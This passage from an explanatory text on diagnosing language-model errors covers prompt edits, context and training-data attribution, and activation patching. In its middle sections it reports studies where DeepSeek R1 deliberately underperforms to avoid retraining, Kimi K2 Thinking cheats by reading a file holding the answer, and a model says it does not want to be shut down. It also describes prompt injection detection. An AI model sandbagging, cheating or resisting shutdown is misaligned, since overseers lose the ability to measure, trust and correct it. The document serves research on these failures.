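- Another agent receives only a description of the edit, such as "remove this character from the story", writes its own version and checks that the result is the same. About 90% of cases pass.
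- A judge flags edits that changed several things at once, which can easily happen by accident in a long transcript. About 90% pass this check too.

For Gemma, the number of cases fell from 4,433 to 1,294, mostly because each case had to have a concrete cause. The remaining errors are therefore easier to explain than a typical error.

An investigation with 30 responses per prompt and five judgments costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model. A lighter version, with 10 responses and one judgment, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues used the lighter version to make training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a later project that adapted the pipeline for the same purpose.

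### Separating the meaning from the wording

Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning, and models often react to changes in wording alone. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

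They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes a similar share of the text, because paraphrasing more of the text has a bigger effect. In one medical task, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, which had reported that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Of 120 statistical tests against matched paraphrases, only 5 were significant, all for adding colourful language on the smaller model. Comparing the edits only with repeated samples from the unedited prompt would have made the models look more sensitive. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect of the edit exceeded the random variation between those samples, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

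The tests behind these null results could have missed a real effect, because the medical datasets were small and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. A paraphrase may push answers both ways, while a change of gender pushes them all the same way. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses, making the person female changed hardly any more answers than paraphrasing did. But it consistently lowered the odds the model gave to "professor", by enough to reduce a 50% probability to about 38%.

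In the randomNum case, the model is unlikely to have been reacting only to a change in wording. Removing the rest of the script changed far more text than renaming two parameters, yet the error remained. Several different pairs of neutral names also reduced the error. Trying several replacements like this is a useful check when an investigator can't make a matched paraphrase.

A language model that writes the edits may also make changes nobody asked for. Suppose an investigator suspects that the shop's chatbot gives the wrong returns period more often to angry customers, and asks a model to rewrite an angry message calmly. The model will probably fix the message's typos too. If the error disappears, either change could be the reason.

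*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second rewrite to deal with this. The rewriting model turns the calm message back into an angry one, and the investigator compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the comparison better isolates the effect of tone. The method assumes that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that these changes don't interact with the one under study. It would fail if typos confused the chatbot only in angry messages. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, which score other models' responses, so using it to explain errors goes beyond what they tested.

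Random sampling can hide small effects even when an edit is clean. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by placing the same saved response after the original prompt and after the edited one, then comparing the probabilities the model gives to each next token. Any difference must come from the prompt, because the rest of the text is the same.

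Their edit added a suggestion that the writer of a story about a moral conflict was in the wrong. This lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model's verdicts from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found that the model acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses. Comparing probabilities can show where such an influence appears in a response, even if the text never mentions it. This requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. It also can't replace resampling, because it doesn't show how the response would have continued if an early word had been different.

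### Several causes at once

Removing one cause may do little if others remain. Singh and colleagues studied this by having an AI agent running on Kimi K2.5 improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, the agent found a legal review stating that the main customer, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the agent disclosed this or similar concerns in the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something mundane, the agent never did.

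Disclosure isn't necessarily an error, but the method is the same. These are the rates after various changes:

| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Statement that the work runs automatically, with little review, removed | 51% |
| Review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says the operations are legal | 56% |
| Company moved from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
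| Prompt says disclosure would cause the company significant damage | 64% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | about 3% |

The ethical content had the largest effect, but more than half of the disclosures still occurred without it. The combined edit shows that the other factors in the prompt account for nearly all of these remaining disclosures. Someone who tested only the ethical content might have concluded that the agent had some hidden reason for them.

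Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate by just 6 points when it was the only change. After the researchers had removed several other factors, the move still lowered the rate by only 5 points, from 18% to 13%. But when they also removed a sentence saying that the company had described its customer vaguely to investors, the move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the vague description had given the agent another reason to disclose, which hid the effect of the country.

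This is plausible, but the evidence for the last step is weaker than it looks. The claim is that the effect of the country grew from 5 points to 16. That 11-point increase is calculated from four measured rates, each with its own sampling error. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of the increase would be about 7 points, so chance could explain much of it.

When there are too many factors to test every combination, the investigator can remove each factor from the full prompt one at a time, then start from a prompt with none of them and add each one back alone. For six factors, this takes 14 prompts, including the versions with all and none of the factors, instead of 64. Removing factors one at a time can miss a cause when another factor produces the same error, as with the shop's two outdated pages, but adding either page back alone would reveal its effect. This method can still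 miss a cause that has an effect only in combination with one or two others.

### Measured effects and stated motives

In one version of the experiment, the agent had to give a reason each time it changed the email. Its reasons did not match the sizes of the effects:

| Motive | Share of disclosing runs that cited it | Drop in disclosure after the related edit |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points |
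| Complying with the law | 97% | 9 points |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | 30 points |

The agent cited the most influential of the three factors least often. Its answers were more accurate when the researchers made it rank five motives after a run. It most often put human rights first, which matched the experiments. Counting how often a model mentions a motive is therefore a poor way to judge how much the motive mattered, and a forced ranking may be better. This is only one case, though, and the researchers took the five options from their own earlier analysis.

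Effect sizes aren't a perfect standard either. The ethical edit removed the offending content, whereas the legal edit added an assurance that the agent might not have believed. In a related scenario about displacing people to build infrastructure, a general statement that everything was legal lowered disclosure from 62% to 33%, while one citing particular laws lowered it only to 46%. It therefore helps to try several versions of each edit before ranking causes by effect size.

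The recipient of the email also made a large difference. The agent disclosed its concerns in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% of emails to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Ethical concerns alone don't explain this pattern. The content of the review and the recipient's financial stake both seem to have mattered, so the cause may not be a single motive.

### Edits that miss their target

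A model may read an edit and disregard it. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to its retraining. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. To test whether it had misunderstood what the user wanted, the researchers added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. It still did badly in 34.9% of runs. When they read the reasoning, they found that R1 had noted the sentence but then given priority to the warning about retraining, so this result no longer seemed to count against a misunderstanding. More thorough clarifications brought the rate down to 4.2%.

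A null result is therefore weak evidence until the investigator has checked that the edit changed how the model interpreted the situation. The logged reasoning can help with this check, even though it omits things. In the email study, references to human rights disappeared from the agent's stated reasons after the researchers removed the ethical content, which suggests the edit worked as intended.

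An edit can also add a new cause while removing an old one. Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number with unreliable feedback, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file that contained the number. To test whether the pressure of being assessed was responsible, the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead, and cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning also treated the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick more often, which probably encouraged cheating, so the true effect of the assessment may have been larger than the measured drop of 20 points. Comparing the reasoning before and after an edit is a good way to notice such side effects, and a differently worded edit may avoid them.

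Deleting text can leave a prompt that no user would write, with a missing section or a reference to a document that is no longer there. The model may then respond to that oddity. It is usually better to replace the text with something ordinary of similar length, as Singh and colleagues did with the mundane legal review.

Artificial prompts may also make a model suspect that it is being tested. Kimi K2.5 expressed this suspicion in fewer than 10% of the email runs. The researchers excluded those runs from the analysis, though the model behaved much the same in them as in the others. That similarity is reassuring, but the model may have had suspicions in other runs that it didn't write down. The investigator should at least count such remarks separately for each version of the prompt, because an edit could change the behaviour just by making the scenario less believable. Starting from a real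 transcript and changing as little as possible reduces this risk.

### Cures without causes

Some edits remove an error without revealing where it came from. Asking the model to be careful may fix many unrelated mistakes, and deleting a long document removes everything in it. Changing the suspected cause and predicting the new error gives better evidence. If the shop's investigator changes "60 days" to "45 days" on both outdated pages and the chatbot starts answering 45, the chatbot is getting its figure from those pages. Deleting the pages would show this less clearly, because the chatbot might then search elsewhere or decline to answer.

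In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed the default to "testchannel_abc123", Gemma stopped using "xqc", and they concluded that it had been copying the default. Replacing "xqc" with the name of another real streamer would be a stronger test, because Gemma should then look up that streamer if it was copying the default.

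Sometimes the cause lies outside the prompt. Gemma explained a strange expression in some computer code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was an artefact of the program that had reconstructed the code. Gemma gave the same explanation when it saw the expression without the surrounding code, which suggests that it had learned the wrong association in training rather than being misled by the context. Prompt edits can support that conclusion by ruling out alternatives, but they can't identify the training data responsible.

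Other causes, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is in a test, have no text that an investigator could change. Singh and colleagues recommend testing such a factor with several indirect edits. An investigator might make the file names more realistic, add the clutter of an ordinary working day, or move the same decision into a different kind of task. Each edit has its own side effects, so none is conclusive, but if all of them moved the rate in the same direction, that would be fairly good evidence.

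## Scoring which inputs and training examples mattered

Editing a prompt by hand works best when the investigator already suspects particular causes. But a chatbot's context may contain a hundred retrieved sentences, and its training data may contain billions of documents. Attribution methods score each sentence or document for its contribution to an output. An investigator can use the scores to decide where to look first, but a low score is easy to misread.

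### Removing one sentence at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The investigator removes one sentence from the context, and the model computes how probable the original response is without it:

score of sentence i = ln P(response | full context) − ln P(response | context without sentence i)

The response stays fixed, as in Im and colleagues' comparison, so there is no sampling noise, but the investigator needs the model's token probabilities. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that scoring n sentences takes n + 1 runs of the model, which can take far more compute than generating the response did.

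Suppose the context of the shop's chatbot has three sentences. Sentences A and B give the outdated limit of 60 days, one from the policy page and one from the list of questions. Sentence C explains that returning an item by post is free. These are invented probabilities of the answer "60 days", along with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale with no upper or lower limit:

| Sentences in the context | Probability | Log-odds |
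|---|---|---|
| A, B or both, with C | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| A, B or both, without C | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Only C | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| None | 0.01 | −4.60 |

As before, removing either outdated sentence alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both at zero and ranks the sentence about postage first.

This kind of redundancy is common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 154 questions about long PDFs. For 19.5% of them, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passage that the benchmark listed as its source. In a separate experiment on documents with such copies, the researchers masked only the listed passage, and four models still gave 76% to 94% of the answers they had previously got right. When the researchers masked every copy they knew of, the share fell to between 20% and 53%. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions,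 but the difference is large for all four models. Someone who masked a single passage would often wrongly conclude that the answer hadn't come from the document.

### Shapley values and gradients

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle redundancy by averaging. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that sentence is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sentences one by one to an empty context. If sentences A and B give the same information, adding A has a large effect when B is not yet there and none when it is, so the two share the credit.

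Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every possible combination of sentences. With 98 sentences there are about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, so practical methods estimate the values. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the idea to single tokens. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to cut unneeded text from a context, found that leave-one-out is reasonable when compute is limited but less accurate.

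Gradient methods score tokens without removing them. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how quickly the response's probability would change if those numbers changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the tokens. However, a slight change can have a different effect from a removal. If A and B together have already pushed the probability close to its maximum, slightly changing either one may have almost no effect, so both can get low scores. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

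### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed removing many sentences at once:

1. Make a number of altered contexts, often 32, leaving each sentence out with a probability of one half.
2. For each altered context, record the probability of the original response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, called the lasso, favours sparse models, in which most weights are zero.
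4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call this general approach local explanation, because a simple function approximates the model near one input. The scores therefore apply to one response to one prompt, and another customer's question would require fitting a new function.

With three sentences there are only eight possible contexts, so the shop can use all of them. A's weight is then the average log-odds in the four contexts that include it minus the average in the four that don't, or 2.96 − (−0.64) = 3.60. (The lasso would shrink this slightly.) These are the scores from three methods, all in log-odds:

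| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60 days (policy page) | 0 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| B: 60 days (list of questions) | 0 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| C: free postage | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

ContextCite correctly ranks both outdated sentences first, but its linear model makes poor predictions here because a sum of separate weights can't represent "A or B is enough". It predicts that removing A alone would lower the probability of "60 days" from 99% to 80%, but the probability falls only to 96%. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues suspected that the method would have trouble when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few altered contexts and checking the linear model's predictions on those.

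Yuan and colleagues saw credit split this way on real documents. When the context contained copies of a fact, ContextCite gave the listed passage about a third of the score it gave comparable passages without copies. The listed passage's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, low enough that an investigator who read only the top few results would miss it.

The method needs few runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences. The number of runs grows in proportion to how many sentences matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences in the context. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An explanation then still takes about 32 times as much computation as the response, although the runs can happen in parallel.

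If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", scoring may find no source for the second sentence because the model worked out the age from the first. Removing a sentence can also change what a later "he" refers to.

ContextCite is particularly useful when planted text caused the wrong answer. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or document contains hidden instructions to the model. An investigator might easily overlook them in a long page. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the attack.

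### Accuracy and cost of later methods

A common accuracy test removes random groups of sentences and compares the effects with those the scores predict. The result is a rank correlation, where 1 means the scores put the effects in exactly the right order. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, used this test on three models and three datasets:

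| Method | How it scores sentences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Random removals and a linear fit | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| TracLLM | Search combined with leave-one-out | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values for tokens | 0.11 to 0.56 |

ContextCite has an advantage on this test because it fits its weights to the same kind of data. Trinh and colleagues also checked whether the models could still answer correctly with only the top-ranked passages, or without them. TracLLM did best in seven of these nine comparisons, so the choice of method depends partly on what the investigator wants to predict.

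AttriBoT can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. It reuses computation for the text before each removed sentence, scores whole paragraphs before scoring the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, and can use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Liu and colleagues found that a paragraph's score correlated strongly with the sum of its sentences' scores (0.97). But if two paragraphs both contain the information that caused the answer, removing either one may change little, so the first stage might discard both.

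Another approach learns the scores from attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. A model has hundreds of sets of these weights, and averaging them works well for some models and badly for others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used removal experiments to learn which sets to rely on. Training took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then took less than half the time of a single run and was about as accurate as fitting a new linear model using many removals. The method would suit a company that investigates thousands of errors, but it requires access to the model's internals.

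Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out score doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. It grows roughly as √(ln(1/ε))/ε for a permitted error of ε, and no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out, an assumption the researchers checked on a one-billion-parameter model. Their algorithm still estimates leave-one-out scores, so it would also give the shop's two outdated sentences scores near zero.

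### Supporting an answer and causing it

When a chatbot cites a source, readers usually check whether the source supports the statement. Attribution methods are meant to find what caused the chatbot to make the statement. A chatbot that misreads "30 days, or 60 for members" may tell everyone 60 days, an answer that the passage caused but doesn't support. A model may also answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees with the answer but didn't cause it.

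Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory despite having a source. They took answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation.

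The rates depend on how implausible the replacement is. When the false year was only two to five years away from the real one, one model's rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% and another's fell from 13.3% to 8.5%. A model might also read an edited passage and reject it because it looks wrong, and the researchers would count that as memory.

They then tested whether methods that need less computation could identify the answers that came from memory. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random answer from memory above a random one from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Software that checks whether the passages support the answer did no better than guessing on any of the six models. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on.

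The best signals, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. But they mostly detected whether the model already knew the fact. Abbas and colleagues found 220 answers that one model could also give without any passages, and it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. So the fact that a model knows an answer is poor evidence that it relied on memory.

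Trinh and colleagues studied the same problem by further training models on some documents, then mixing passages from those documents with passages from documents the models hadn't seen. None of the four methods produced scores that showed which passages the model had already learned, and the best was right 52% of the time. Further training also changed which passages ranked highest, although the passages stayed the same.

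A score near zero may mean that the sentence was irrelevant, that another sentence repeated its information, or that the model had already learned that information in training. The investigator can test for repetition by removing all the copies, and for earlier learning by asking the question with an empty context.

### Training examples

If the model makes the same mistake with an empty context, the cause is probably in its training. Gemma's mistaken account of a compiler trick seemed to come from its training. A later section describes faulty training data that led a model to reply unexpectedly in Russian.

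The most direct test would remove a suspected document from the training data and train the model again, but that is far too expensive for a large model. An influence function estimates the result from the model as it is:

influence = ∇ln P(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ln P(example)

The two gradients, marked ∇, show which changes to the weights would make the output and the training example more probable. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how the final weights would change if the example counted more in training. A positive influence means that this change would make the output more likely. Removing one of N examples changes the log-probability of the output by about −influence/N.

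Suppose a model has a single weight, and training with squared error sets it to the average of ten numbers. Nine of them are 30 and one is 60, so the weight is 33. The method predicts that removing the 60 would lower the weight by (60 − 33)/10 = 2.7, to 30.3. Retraining without the 60 gives exactly 30. The prediction is slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in how much one example counts, and removing the example is a larger change.

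Large models require rougher approximations. With a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) treated separate parts of the network as independent and approximated each part's share of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. Computing gradients for the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they searched only part of it, selecting candidates partly by shared keywords.

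The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which isn't true of large language models. The researchers therefore interpreted their scores as estimates of what would happen if the finished model were nudged towards the example while staying close to its current behaviour. This is related to retraining without the example, but the results may differ.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences, but that outputs generally didn't depend on just a few. Most errors are therefore unlikely to trace back to a single document. In smaller models, the most influential sequences often just shared words with the output. In the largest, they were more often related in meaning. For example, when a model said it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential sequences for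 the largest model involved themes like survival and AI systems with humanlike emotions. Influence also carried over between languages more in larger models.

Surprisingly, training text had almost no influence if it mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order from the sentence being studied. For example, text that mentioned George Washington before the phrase "first US president" did little to help a model produce his name after that phrase.

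### Matching the exact words

OLMoTrace, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2025, takes a simpler approach. It searches the trillions of tokens of training data behind Ai2's OLMo models for long passages that appear word for word in a response, and shows users the matching documents within seconds. This is possible because Ai2 publishes its training data, which most companies don't.

A match proves that the words were in the training data. It doesn't show that the model would have written something else without them, and the search tool's developers warn against interpreting the results as causes. A common false claim may appear in thousands of documents, so removing the ones shown would change nothing. The search can also miss a document that influenced the answer but uses different wording, such as one in another language. If a quotation looks invented, a match can quickly show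 that it existed before the model wrote it.

As with citations, the text that best supports a claim may not be the text that most affects the model. In work presented in 2025, Chang and colleagues at Google computed gradient-based influence scores for an eight-billion-parameter model over its entire training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact. But when they gave the model an extra training step on the passages each method had chosen, those from the gradient-based method raised the probability the model assigned to the fact by more than those from the keyword search.

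### Checking the scores by retraining

Researchers can check influence scores by retraining small models, or by repeating only the last stage of a larger model's training. If examples with high scores mattered, leaving them out should change the output more than leaving out the same number of random ones. A stricter test is whether the scores predict the size of the change.

Ilyas and Engstrom reported in 2025 that on large models, existing methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the actual results of retraining. Their own method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole training process instead of approximating it from the final weights. In their tests, which included fine-tuning a language model, its predictions came close to the actual results. But the method requires replaying the training run exactly, which usually only the developer can do.

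Retraining can also be part of the method. Liaw and colleagues describe a 2026 algorithm by Gunn that uses a limited number of training runs to predict how removing many different sets of training examples would affect the model. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of removals, but halving the permitted prediction error takes about four times as many runs. The algorithm's accuracy guarantee assumes that training responds smoothly to changes in the data. Even a few dozen runs would be too expensive for the main stage of training a frontier model, though perhaps not for a short fine-tuning stage suspected of causing an error.

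Li and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on language models. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also raise a more basic objection, that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. For large models, I would use influence scores mainly to shortlist training examples that may have contributed to the wrong answer. The investigator can then fine-tune a small model with and without those examples, although it may generalise from them differently than the large model does.

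### Two negative results

Researchers have also raised general objections to attribution. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to an image classifier. They gradually replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a lot. But maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed. These maps looked much like the output of a program that outlines the edges in a picture, and people found them convincing because they would also look at an object's edges.

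The result is a strong reason not to use those two methods to explain why a trained model made a mistake. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test, but passing shows only that a method is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images confounded the test, because on some tasks even good maps for two different models could look alike. The experiments also provide little evidence about ContextCite, which measures changes in the model's own output probabilities.

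Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result about methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a baseline, such as a blank or average input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

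Suppose two models predict heart disease from blood pressure alone. Both give a risk of 20% at a baseline of 120 and 80% at 150. The first model's prediction keeps rising with pressure, but the second's peaks at 140 and is falling by 150. Completeness requires a score of 60 points for blood pressure in both models. Someone who sees only this score can't tell whether slightly higher pressure would raise or lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same problem arises with many features. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, using such scores can be no better than guessing for some questions about how changing a feature would affect the output.

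This means we can't rely on the scores alone to tell a rejected applicant which way to change a feature, or to establish that a model ignores a feature near a particular input. It doesn't show that the scores fail on every real model, since they can answer these questions correctly for simple models, such as linear ones. They also still account for the total difference from the baseline. ContextCite's sparse fit doesn't strictly meet either condition, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it, but its weights can also be wrong about the effect of an individual removal, as in the shop's case.

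Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it.

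## Tracing the computation inside the model

Editing a prompt or removing a training example can show that the text or example affected the answer, but not how. To find the model's intermediate steps, investigators record and change its activations while it runs.

### Layers, neurons and features

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position with many simple units called neurons. Attention and the MLP both add their results to a running total that later layers use. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability.

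A single neuron is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

### Patching an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, an investigator can proceed like this:

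1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, for example the output of one layer's MLP at one position.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat this for the other layers and positions.

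Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour under study "clean" and the other one "corrupted". (The names are awkward for explaining errors, because the clean prompt is then the one that produces the mistake.) The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", expressed as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

normalised effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

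Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and 2 after the patch. The normalised effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75, so patching this one activation closes three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The choice of prompts determines what the investigator finds. Activations that only represent that the text is in English are the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect. To find where the model represents the language, the investigator could use an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the second prompt. For the shop's chatbot, the investigator could compare the original context with a copy in which both outdated pages say 30 days instead of 60. Patching could then show at which layers and positions the number from those pages affects the answer.

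Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model will often lower the logit of "Paris". This shifts the difference towards "Rome" even if the logit of "Rome" hasn't risen, so it helps to check both logits separately.

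### Sufficient and necessary components

Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back "Rome". Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the model needed the original one to say "Rome". These tests can give opposite results. Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
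|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either one is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

An investigator who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss components that matter. Either of the shop's outdated pages in the prompt was enough on its own, and the same kind of redundancy occurs inside models. Attention layers consist of separate units called heads, and when researchers disable an important head, another sometimes performs its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. The disabled head then appears less than a third as important as it really is, though an effect of that size is usually still visible.

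In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching a single head had a normalised effect of 1.02. Munigety also found features that responded strongly to particular names. Disabling such a feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, from an average of 3.7, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts with fifteen such features disabled. Judged by accuracy alone, these features would seem to do almost nothing.

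A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer only because its output already includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize". The head is also essential to the computation, but restoring its output alone doesn't bring back "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing.

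### Building an attribution graph

Patching tests one component at a time and doesn't reveal what a component represents. An attribution graph instead connects many labelled features, from the prompt to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic builds one.

Researchers first train a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' output while keeping most of its features inactive. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

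The researchers then run the original model on one prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add an error term to make up the difference. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. A feature's contribution to a later one is then a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The contributions add up to the later feature's total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Its total input is 6, and the graph leaves the error term's share, one sixth, unexplained.

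Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They label each remaining feature by reading texts in which it is active, and group features with similar roles. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by turning groups of features up or down in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

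### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

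In the graph, "Dallas" features contributed directly to "Austin". They also contributed indirectly by activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed.

They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than just disrupting the original answer, which almost any damage could do, because they could predict the new answer from the graph.

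If a model gave a wrong answer to a question like this, a graph could help locate the mistake. Strong "Texas" features would suggest that the model had identified the state but failed to recall its capital. If features for another state were active instead, the model more likely went wrong in the first step, identifying the state.

### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest gap between cause and stated reason appeared when the researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59. It answered 95, and its graph showed two paths running in parallel:

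| Path | Main steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | About 92 |
| Last digit | Add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

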